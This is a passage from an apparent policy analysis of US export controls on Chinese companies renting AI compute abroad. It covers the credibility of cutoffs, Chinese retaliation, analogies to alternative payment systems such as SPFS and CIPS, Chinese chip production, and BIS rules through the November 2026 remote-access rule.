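Tan's claim that Washington can use this lever only once is too strong if taken literally. The United States has imposed technology restrictions on China and then paused or lifted them. It suspended its 2025 controls on subsidiaries of restricted companies for a year, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* explains, and it lifted the ZTE ban within months. Nothing technical prevents a provider from restoring a customer's access.

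A government can also restrict access without cutting it off completely. It can limit cluster size, block new contracts but allow existing ones to continue, or give customers time to leave. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May restated the license requirement for Chinese companies' overseas sites but did not require legitimate data centers to stop operating. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule gave data centers already serving Chinese customers 90 days to get a license.

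Fishman advises against tightening restrictions step by step. The target starts looking for other suppliers as soon as the first restriction appears, so it is better prepared for each later step. This is a strong objection to limits that only get tighter, but a weaker one to limits that a government loosens when a customer behaves as it wants, because the customer then has something to gain by staying. Heim and Egan's proposal would allow such loosening, but the United States has not tried it with compute. When it has reversed restrictions, it has mostly done so after bargaining between governments.

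Washington may find a cutoff hard to undo. After the November rule, Asian data centers approached American customers. If those customers sign contracts for several years, the former Chinese customers can't easily return. Operators couldn't quickly add capacity either, because new orders for B300 chips were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Washington would then have little to offer a Chinese developer in return for a concession.

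Tan's claim is most convincing as a point about surprise. Washington can restrict rentals more than once, but after the first time every renter knows it may happen again and can keep spare chips, save its work elsewhere and avoid relying on one provider. Later threats would probably have less effect unless renters became dependent again.

Tan suggests that if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the legal authority alone could also help the government win concessions, because Chinese companies would know it could restrict their access. Leaving the authority unused would preserve both the rentals and the intelligence, but the threat would work only if the companies believed the government was willing to carry it out.

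### When Microsoft cut off Nayara

A dispute in India shows what can happen when a cloud company suspends a customer. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, mainly because of Rosneft's stake. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, although both companies are based outside the EU.

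Nayara's employees lost access to company email and data. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data and tools it had fully paid for. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, so its staff could communicate, and sued Microsoft for breach of contract.

The Delhi High Court issued a notice on July 28. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court allowed Nayara to bring the case back if the problem recurred. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) adds that Microsoft was still discussing the continuity of service with the EU.

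Nayara had to scale back its refinery, but that was because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. The loss of Microsoft's services disrupted its office work and lasted less than two weeks. The suspension also came with no demand that Nayara could easily meet, since it couldn't make Rosneft sell its stake. The case therefore provides evidence about how a cutoff works in practice, but little evidence about whether the threat of a cutoff can coerce anyone.

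A large AI cluster would be much harder to replace than email. But a Chinese renter in Malaysia might also go to a local court, especially if it had paid several years in advance. The operator could then face American penalties if it kept serving the customer and a lawsuit if it stopped. The dispute also gives developers a reason to keep copies of their weights and data on systems the provider doesn't control, which would make a later cutoff less damaging.

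### What a cutoff would cost the United States

A threat is less believable if carrying it out would hurt the state that makes it. A cutoff would cost American providers revenue from Chinese customers, and Oracle may be particularly exposed because of its business with ByteDance. In November 2026, though, the market for AI chips was strong enough to soften the loss. The price of renting a B300 fell that month but was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. A provider that lost a Chinese customer had a good chance of finding a replacement, perhaps at a lower price.

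Much of the cost of a cutoff would fall outside the United States. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share could reach 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Developers there rely mainly on bank loans. Since 2023, data centers in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which are made jointly by several banks. Banks in the region provided 31 percent, more than European or Chinese banks. American investors are exposed too, since US private equity firms own four of the ten largest data center companies.

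A cutoff does more harm when contracts run five to seven years, because a lender may have financed a building on a Chinese tenant's promise to pay rent for that long. If Washington forces the tenant out, it hurts banks in Singapore and Malaysia, and the US needs those countries' governments for inspections and enforcement.

Chinese retaliation is a much bigger danger than lost rent. Farrell and Newman's 2019 article dealt mostly with American power, but in a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs* they argued that China had learned to use its own chokepoints. Its strongest is rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, cars and weapons. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply.

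In April 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earths in response to President Trump's tariffs. According to Fishman, Ford temporarily closed a factory because it was short of magnets, and the weapons maker Raytheon searched for another source of a mineral it needed for Tomahawk missiles. Washington then reduced tariffs in return for a suspension of the controls. When China imposed broader restrictions later that year, Washington responded by suspending its controls on subsidiaries and starting to ease restrictions on Nvidia chips. Both times, China used its control of a scarce input to change American policy. Supporters of renting out compute hope to change Chinese policy in the same way.

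China's threat worked partly because it cost China little. According to Fishman, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and their magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US output by more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the damage would be far greater than China's lost sales.

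Fishman thinks China will find it harder to replace advanced chips, the dollar and jet engines than the United States will find it to replace rare earths, so he does not conclude that the United States has to give in. In his view, Washington's main weakness is that it backs down when markets fall or prices rise. If Chinese leaders also expect Washington to back down, they will consider a lasting cutoff unlikely, and the threat will achieve less, however much the compute is worth to them.

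China reacted to the November 2026 rule with more restraint than it had shown in 2025, at least at first. The day after Washington announced the rule, the Chinese commerce ministry said the US had "abused export controls" and promised countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked for talks. The response came days before Xi hosted Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

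On November 9, China had already extended its suspension of the 2025 rare earth controls by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. After the summit, it extended its suspension of a separate group of mineral controls until January 27, 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets this as an effort to avoid escalation. But both extensions are short, and the wider trade truce expires on January 10, so Beijing may only have postponed its response.

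### What Washington could ask for

The November rule has already changed what Chinese companies do. In the week Washington announced it, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule denied Moonshot a source of compute without giving Washington leverage over its research. Washington did not get the company to build a model differently or reveal anything about one.

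Officials have attached conditions to American chips before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The rule offered large clusters to foreign companies and countries that accepted certain "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It wasn't meant to open those clusters to China. Besides its customer checks, the January 2026 rule on sales to China requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The laboratory doesn't test the AI models that customers train on them.

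Heim and Egan's conditions concern who rents compute and how much. Tan writes only of "policy concessions". None of these proposals would require a Chinese developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to disclose the results, in return for compute. The table lists some possible demands and the difficulties with each.

| Possible demand | Likely cost to the renter | How anyone could check |
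|---|---|---|
| Name the final user | Low for an ordinary company, high for a front | The provider could investigate ownership, but might miss a well-hidden owner |
| Keep each training job below a set size | High for a developer of leading models | The provider could count chips and hours, but not compute rented elsewhere |
| Run a safety test before taking the weights away | Some delay, and some disclosure | A tester could examine the model on the rented chips, but the developer could change it later |
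| Publish a safety report | Low to moderate | Outsiders could repeat the tests if the developer also published the weights |
| Do no military work | Possibly very high, if Beijing objects | A provider could rarely tell |

The ban on military work is probably the demand Washington cares about most, but it is the hardest to enforce through a provider. A size limit is easier to check but would take away much of the reason to rent.

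A safety test may be the most realistic demand. Many developers already test their models, so the extra burden could be small compared with losing a cluster. The developer would still have to trust the tester with its weights, and Beijing might refuse to let an American agency run the test. A tester that both governments accepted would make the demand easier to accept. Washington could then enforce it with a mild penalty, such as a delay in renewing the contract, so that the provider would keep the customer and could continue monitoring it.

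## Whether dependence drives rivals to build their own infrastructure

The threat of a cutoff weakens as a renter's alternatives improve, and it gives the renter's government a reason to improve them. Heim and Egan's case for renting therefore depends on whether renting compute to rivals pushes them toward independence more than refusing would. China has had only a few years to respond to American chip controls. Finance offers a longer record of such responses. Russia, China and Europe have each built a way to make payments without SWIFT or without American banks.

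### Russia's SPFS

Russia's central bank created its own messaging network, SPFS, in 2014, after Western governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Crimea. Like SWIFT, SPFS carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't move the money. It was created expressly to make such sanctions less effective, according to *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024), an alert from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office.

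Russia built SPFS because it feared being cut off from SWIFT, but its banks kept using SWIFT heavily for years afterward, and most of the move away came after the cutoff. *Russia without SWIFT* (Komersant Ukrainian, 2025) cites estimates by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that Russian traffic on SWIFT fell by 55.5 percent in 2022, to 70 million messages, which implies about 157 million the year before. The service puts the 2024 figure at 18 million, with almost no domestic payments left. Ukraine has an interest in making Russia look isolated, but a steep fall is plausible because Russian banks could use SPFS to pay each other.

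SPFS has spread much less abroad. It had 584 users at the end of 2024, 177 of them foreign, according to TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*. SWIFT has more than 11,000 users. Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025) reports that SPFS message traffic grew by 23 percent that year, but only 18 foreign institutions joined.

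Foreign banks have good reason not to join SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT. In November 2024 OFAC warned that it could sanction any foreign bank that did. The EU has banned its own banks outside Russia from using SPFS, and the European Commission also lists a ban on EU companies doing business with third-country banks connected to it. PwC Legal's *The EU's 20th and 21st Russia sanctions packages* describes further bans on such banks. Russia's central bank has hidden the list of SPFS participants since April 2022.

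Russia has still moved most of its trade out of Western currencies. Rubles made up 60 percent of its foreign trade payments in February 2026, while the share in currencies of countries Russia calls unfriendly fell to 13.1 percent, according to TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the payments went through SPFS, but they do show that a large economy can manage with few dollars if its trading partners will accept something else.

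### China's CIPS

The People's Bank of China launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, on October 8, 2015, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025). Its main purpose was to make the yuan easier to use abroad, and SWIFT had not cut China off. CIPS carries messages and settles payments, but only in yuan. Some banks, called direct participants, hold an account in the system, and others go through them, much as a foreign bank reaches the dollar system through an American correspondent. A bank in Kenya could pay a supplier in Shanghai this way without using an American bank.

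CIPS had 19 direct and 176 indirect participants at its launch, according to China Daily. By March 2026 it had 194 direct and 1,597 indirect participants, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). *Turning Chinese* (Light, 2025) reports that CIPS handled 8.2 million payments worth 175 trillion yuan ($24.5 trillion) in 2024. The average payment was about $3 million, so banks use CIPS mostly for large sums.

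American pressure may have increased its use. The daily average reached a record 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026, after the United States attacked Iran and demand for yuan reportedly rose in the Middle East, partly to pay for oil. A Standard Chartered economist also pointed to the yuan's stability and China's continued investment in payment systems. By May the average had fallen to 674 billion yuan, only 5 percent more than a year earlier.

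CIPS replaces less of SWIFT than these sums suggest, because a large proportion of its payments still rely on SWIFT messages, according to FXC Intelligence. The yuan accounted for less than 3 percent of payments on SWIFT in June 2026, compared with 51 percent for the dollar. These figures exclude payments made outside SWIFT, so they somewhat understate the yuan's role. CIPS also can't settle payments in dollars, so a bank that loses its dollar accounts can use it only if the other party accepts yuan.

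### Europe's INSTEX

Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX in 2019, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. It was meant to let European companies trade with Iran without moving money into or out of the country. Suppose a German company sells medicine to an Iranian hospital while a French company buys pistachios from an Iranian exporter. The French company would pay the German one in euros, and the hospital would pay the exporter in rials. A partner organization in Iran would keep the matching accounts.

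INSTEX, Europe's mechanism for trade with Iran, could work only if trade flowed in both directions. In May 2019 the Trump administration canceled the waivers that had protected some buyers of Iranian oil, and European purchases ended, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. Europe then bought little from Iran to offset its exports.

INSTEX completed its only transaction in March 2020, for about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medication. AP's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023) reports that its ten European shareholders decided to dissolve it three years later.

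In a statement published by the UK government, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran for blocking further deals for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*. Both accounts are probably partly true, because Iran had little to gain from a channel used mainly for humanitarian goods, and many European companies had more business to lose in America than to win in Iran.

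Farrell and Newman had expected networks to change fastest if American allies built the alternatives. But INSTEX, a European system set up to allow trade with Iran despite US sanctions, handled very little trade even though ten European governments backed it.

### Why the alternatives stayed small

Building a payment system takes less time than getting others to join it. INSTEX was ready for its first transaction in about a year, and SPFS existed long before Russia needed it. Governments with authority over the main network can also punish those who join an alternative, as the United States and the EU have done with SPFS.

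None of the three systems can settle payments in dollars. Russia and China have instead moved some of their trade into other currencies. SPFS has largely replaced SWIFT inside Russia, where the government could tell banks what to use, but remains marginal elsewhere.

Replacing rented compute would be a different problem for China from building a rival payment network. A Huawei chip works for its owner whatever other companies use, so China does not have to persuade thousands of foreign institutions to join anything. But it has to manufacture the chips, which is far harder than writing messaging software. Washington slows a rival chip industry by restricting its access to chipmaking machines, memory and foreign factories, rather than by threatening users as it does with a rival payment network.

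### Lost orders and the fear of a cutoff

Renting remote compute could slow Chinese chipmakers by depriving them of customers, revenue and the experience of serving those customers. If this effect is large, ending rentals should bring them a surge of orders and, eventually, better products.

Renting could also speed up rivals' efforts to build their own infrastructure, because a country that relies on foreign data centers knows it could lose access to them. Its government may then subsidize domestic chips and make companies buy them, even if the foreign ones are better. If this fear matters most, Beijing will probably favor domestic chips even while Washington is offering American ones.

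Both effects can occur at once. How much either matters depends on whether Chinese chip factories can fill more orders. A factory that already sells everything it makes loses no sales when ByteDance rents abroad, and can't deliver more chips when the rentals stop.

### How many chips China makes

ChinaTalk's count of about 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chipmakers is a total for several years, not annual output. The smaller companies' figures run only to about mid-2025.

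| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin, owned by Baidu | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

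Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute. The conversion to H100-equivalents uses companies' stated chip speeds, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach them.

These chips also rely more on foreign manufacturing than the table suggests. Huawei got nearly three million TSMC chiplets through Sophgo. If each 910B contains one such chiplet and each 910C contains two, that is more than enough for all the Huawei chips in the table, which would need 1.9 million. Huawei also gets chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so the actual share from each supplier is unknown. The count therefore doesn't show how many chips China could make without foreign factories.

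If Chinese companies lost all of the 1,026,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent, Huawei would need to make roughly 1.34 million 910Cs to replace them. At the rate of 805,000 Huawei chips that AI Frontiers estimates for 2025, this would take about 20 months, with nothing left for other customers. At the American officials' maximum of 200,000 chips a year, it would take almost seven years. Newer chips could shorten both times.

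Epoch AI made a more concrete comparison in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but it is constrained because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The overall gap between China and the United States is smaller than the gap between these sites, since ChinaTalk thinks China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, including what it rents.

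### The chips Beijing kept out

Beijing has favored domestic chips even when Washington allowed sales of American ones. After Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy them. The H200 is much better than the H20, and Chinese companies want it. But in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources.

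At about one H100-equivalent each, the chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips. Beijing was holding back that much compute while its own AI developers ran short.

The policy has had exceptions. In July, *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) discussed a rumored plan to let a handful of the largest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. Some H200s have also reached the mainland. A university's procurement notice of October 21 listed two at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says Beijing is torn because it wants Nvidia out of the Chinese market eventually but needs its chips now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S.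 AI Chips* (2026).

This is strong evidence that access to American chips does not stop China from building its own, but weaker evidence that China builds them because it fears a cutoff. Beijing made self-sufficiency a goal in 2015, long before the chip controls, and may have pursued it for profit and prestige as much as for security. If so, neither renting compute to China nor refusing to would change its plans much.

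Chinese companies meanwhile rented American chips abroad on a large scale, apparently without similar obstruction from Beijing. One possible reason is that renting a cluster in Johor gives Chinese developers good chips for training without putting Nvidia chips in data centers in China, so Huawei keeps its home market. If so, rentals take fewer orders from Huawei than imports would, and supporters of renting can't expect it to hold Huawei back much.

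Chinese companies were also turning to domestic suppliers before Washington restricted rentals. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) described the shift in July 2026, four months before the new rule. Being able to rent had therefore not kept these companies buying Nvidia chips for use in China.

### What happened after November 2026

The new American rule is the first direct test of what happens when renting becomes harder. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for buying and renting Nvidia chips to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources and carried in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its combined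 Nvidia purchase and rental budget, and would move most of it if it lost access completely.

Much of the money would go to chipmakers with close ties to the buyers. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, which it backs, though it expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head. ByteDance is putting more into its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

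Heim and Egan expected a ban to have this effect. But the sources also said domestic production can't keep up with demand. The companies can shift their budgets faster than chipmakers can build factories, so for now some of the money may only raise prices. The spending could still help later, since a chipmaker with large advance orders can more easily finance expansion.

The rule also made expansion harder by tightening Chinese designers' access to TSMC and Samsung. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders and is generally steering Chinese designers toward 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are many generations old. Because Washington restricted foreign compute and part of its replacement at the same time, slow growth in Chinese chip output in 2027 would not by itself show what effect the loss of rentals had.

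Some of the lost spending may not go to Chinese chips. Three of the sources forecast a slowdown in Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment. Alibaba had planned to build up to 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in the long term, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that it may build less. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) argued that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was more pessimistic about the rule, saying, "It sets everyone back in China."

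Both views could be right. Refusing to rent compute to Chinese AI developers probably moves more money to Chinese chipmakers than renting does, which supports Heim and Egan's fifth premise. But it also leaves those developers with less compute for as long as Chinese chip factories fall short. A government may accept that tradeoff if it cares mainly about the next two years, but may not if it worries about Huawei in 2035.

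### Huawei chips for inference

Chinese chips are replacing American ones faster in inference than in training. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model and published the code it uses to run the model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports DeepSeek's own performance figures. The average request contained 98,400 tokens (words or parts of words). Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second. This is fast enough for a commercial service.

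The figures don't show that an Ascend 950 equals one of Nvidia's best chips, because DeepSeek reduces the need for fast chips by storing the results of earlier calculations and reusing them when the same text comes up again. This reuse covered 97.2 percent of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request on average. DeepSeek also kept back parts of the full system, including the software that manages the stored results, so another company can't simply copy the whole service.

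Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the newspaper that inference is easier to move to domestic chips than training because the model's weights stay fixed, so engineers can tune everything around one type of chip. Zhong also expects that moving inference would free high-end chips for developing the next models.

Renting and building can therefore support each other. A Chinese developer can train on rented Nvidia chips abroad and serve its users from Huawei chips at home. Huawei gets experience with real customers, and the developer still gets the best chips for training. Washington's remaining leverage then lies mostly in training, because a cutoff would interrupt the developer's next model but not the service that earns its money.

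### Whether American chips create lasting attachment

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts part of the argument that Nvidia's CUDA software will tie Chinese developers to American chips. Nvidia has refined CUDA for almost twenty years. Developers rely on its large libraries of ready-made code, and their CUDA skills are worth less on other chips. Each new project on CUDA makes the next one more likely to use it.

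The article nevertheless predicts that the attachment will fade. It compares an AI chip to a generator, whose manufacturer has no control over the power once it is running. The owner can add other generators and later replace the original, whereas a utility company controls the supply from day to day. The article also cites American developers that have reduced their reliance on Nvidia. Google DeepMind now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips, and Anthropic has moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google. If they could do this without political pressure, Chinese developers with strong encouragement from their government probably can too.

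These examples show that a capable developer can leave CUDA. But Google and Anthropic moved to other excellent chips that were available in large numbers, while a Chinese developer has to move to weaker chips that are in short supply, and so gives up much more. DeepSeek's work on Ascend is better evidence for the rebuttal because it involves a Chinese developer and a Chinese chip, though it covers only inference. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) notes that developers had tuned most inference software for CUDA, which left Huawei's users with a lot of slow adaptation work. DeepSeek has now done some of that work for them.

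A company that rents out compute can cut off supply, as an electric utility can, which could be an argument for renting. But this power doesn't make customers stay. A factory that depends on an unreliable utility has a strong reason to buy its own generator. CUDA may slow the move to other chips by months or years. The shortage of good alternatives seems to be a stronger reason for customers to stay, but it will weaken as Chinese chip factories improve.

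### Third countries and allies

Tan's warning that customer checks could push third-country data centers toward Chinese chips matters only if China has chips to export. The November rule has probably made that less likely in the short term. If Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all want more domestic chips than the factories can make, fewer will be left for an operator in Malaysia.

Operators have complained, but there is little sign yet that they are leaving American technology. Nvidia's demand that foreign cloud providers earn most of their revenue outside China would "definitely hurt business", according to one reaction quoted by Udinmwen. Asian data center operators need Nvidia's chips more than they need any one group of customers, so they have since looked for American customers. Malaysia has told its operators to follow the US rules.

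That could change once Huawei has chips to spare. The United States could then copy its approach to SPFS and threaten to deny Nvidia chips to operators that install Huawei's. The threat would work as long as Nvidia's chips were much better and most customers wanted them. If the gap narrowed, some operators might choose Huawei and keep their Chinese tenants, and the United States would lose its main source of authority over those sites.

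American allies have less reason to fear a complete cutoff, but some also want to depend less on foreign technology. In November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

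Even under European ownership, these centers would depend partly on the United States. Europe has no chip designer that can replace Nvidia, so they will probably run largely on American chips. American agencies would find it harder to compel a European operator than Amazon or Microsoft, but Washington could still block it from buying new chips. So if allies build their own centers with American chips, the United States will lose more of its ability to monitor compute than of its ability to restrict it.

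## How United States rules have treated remote access

The United States can monitor Chinese companies that rent American chips, license their access or deny it. For years it did none of these. In January 2009, BIS wrote in an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Since 2024, officials and lawmakers have proposed or adopted some version of each approach.

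### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify who their customers were and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had 15 days to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch 2024) includes an analysis of the proposal by Tim Fist.

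Each report would have included the customer's name, the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates of the training run, and the measures protecting the model's weights. That is much more than a government can learn from billing records. But the proposal did not set a compute threshold for these reports. It described the models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which a provider can't count from outside. Fist preferred a threshold based on the number of operations. He also doubted that a French developer, for example, would want an American cloud company to report on its training methods when the two might compete directly.

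The proposal would also have let the Commerce Department order providers to restrict one customer or everyone in a country if it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, so an order could not have stopped a training run already under way. The restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it. It would have been easy to reverse, which is what Heim and Egan wanted from a system of adjustable access.

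BIS never put the proposal into force. The proposal's legal basis was two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in 2021 to counter foreign hackers who used American cloud services, and he later revoked the second, the 2023 order on AI.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration moved from monitoring to licensing with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private.

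This second control mattered for rentals because a renter takes away the model's weights. A provider that trained a model for a foreign customer risked aiding and abetting a violation if the customer exported the model without a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that providers were supposed to ask such customers about their plans and apply for a license if necessary.

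The rule exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm. US export rules measure a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 TPP. The exemption therefore covered about 1,700 H100s a year for each recipient.

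Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Chinese companies kept renting compute remotely. Morrison Foerster notes that the replacement remained vague and that companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

### Sales and rentals in January 2026

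On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which sought to restrict chip rentals. Three days later, the administration published a BIS rule that made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican senators, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, support the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq. The House has passed the bill, but it would become law only if the Senate also passed it and the president signed it.

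Under the H200 rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS reviews export license applications case by case when the buyer is in China and the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, but the faster B200 does not. The rule's conditions on remote users apply only to chips sold under these licenses, but they are still a useful precedent for requiring information about remote users as a condition of an export license.

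BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, according to the Federal Register (2026). A Chinese company might therefore get a license to install H200s in Shenzhen but would normally be refused one for its own data center in Johor, Malaysia. This left renting as the obvious way for such a company to use American chips there.

### The guidance of May 2026

For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign sites into its own worldwide licensing system. When BIS decided not to enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to those chips.

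On May 31, 2026, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which concerned chips "for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The guidance did not mention remote access or say how to treat a chip that a Malaysian company owned and rented to ByteDance, so renting stayed much as it was.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

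BIS announced its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual round of comments beforehand.

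The main provision regulates compute rentals by controlling the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license to export an advanced chip, ship it between foreign countries, or transfer it within one if the supplier knows the chip will go into a data center that will provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Compute is "significant" if its combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12,000,000.

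A supplier can't escape the rule by declining to ask questions. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

BIS also tried to stop operators from dividing a large cluster on paper to stay under the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as if they were one facility. Sites can be linked digitally even if they are far apart. The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that buys chips to serve Indonesian hospitals and then rents them to a large Chinese developer may need a license, even if nobody planned the rental when the chips arrived.

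Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", so BIS is mainly threatening to withhold future shipments.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to Stan and Morrison Foerster, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly. Oracle can therefore equip its site in Johor, Malaysia, without this license. The exemption appears to apply only to this provision, so Oracle would still need a license for chips it planned to rent to ByteDance in large numbers.

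The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system.

### How much compute the threshold allows

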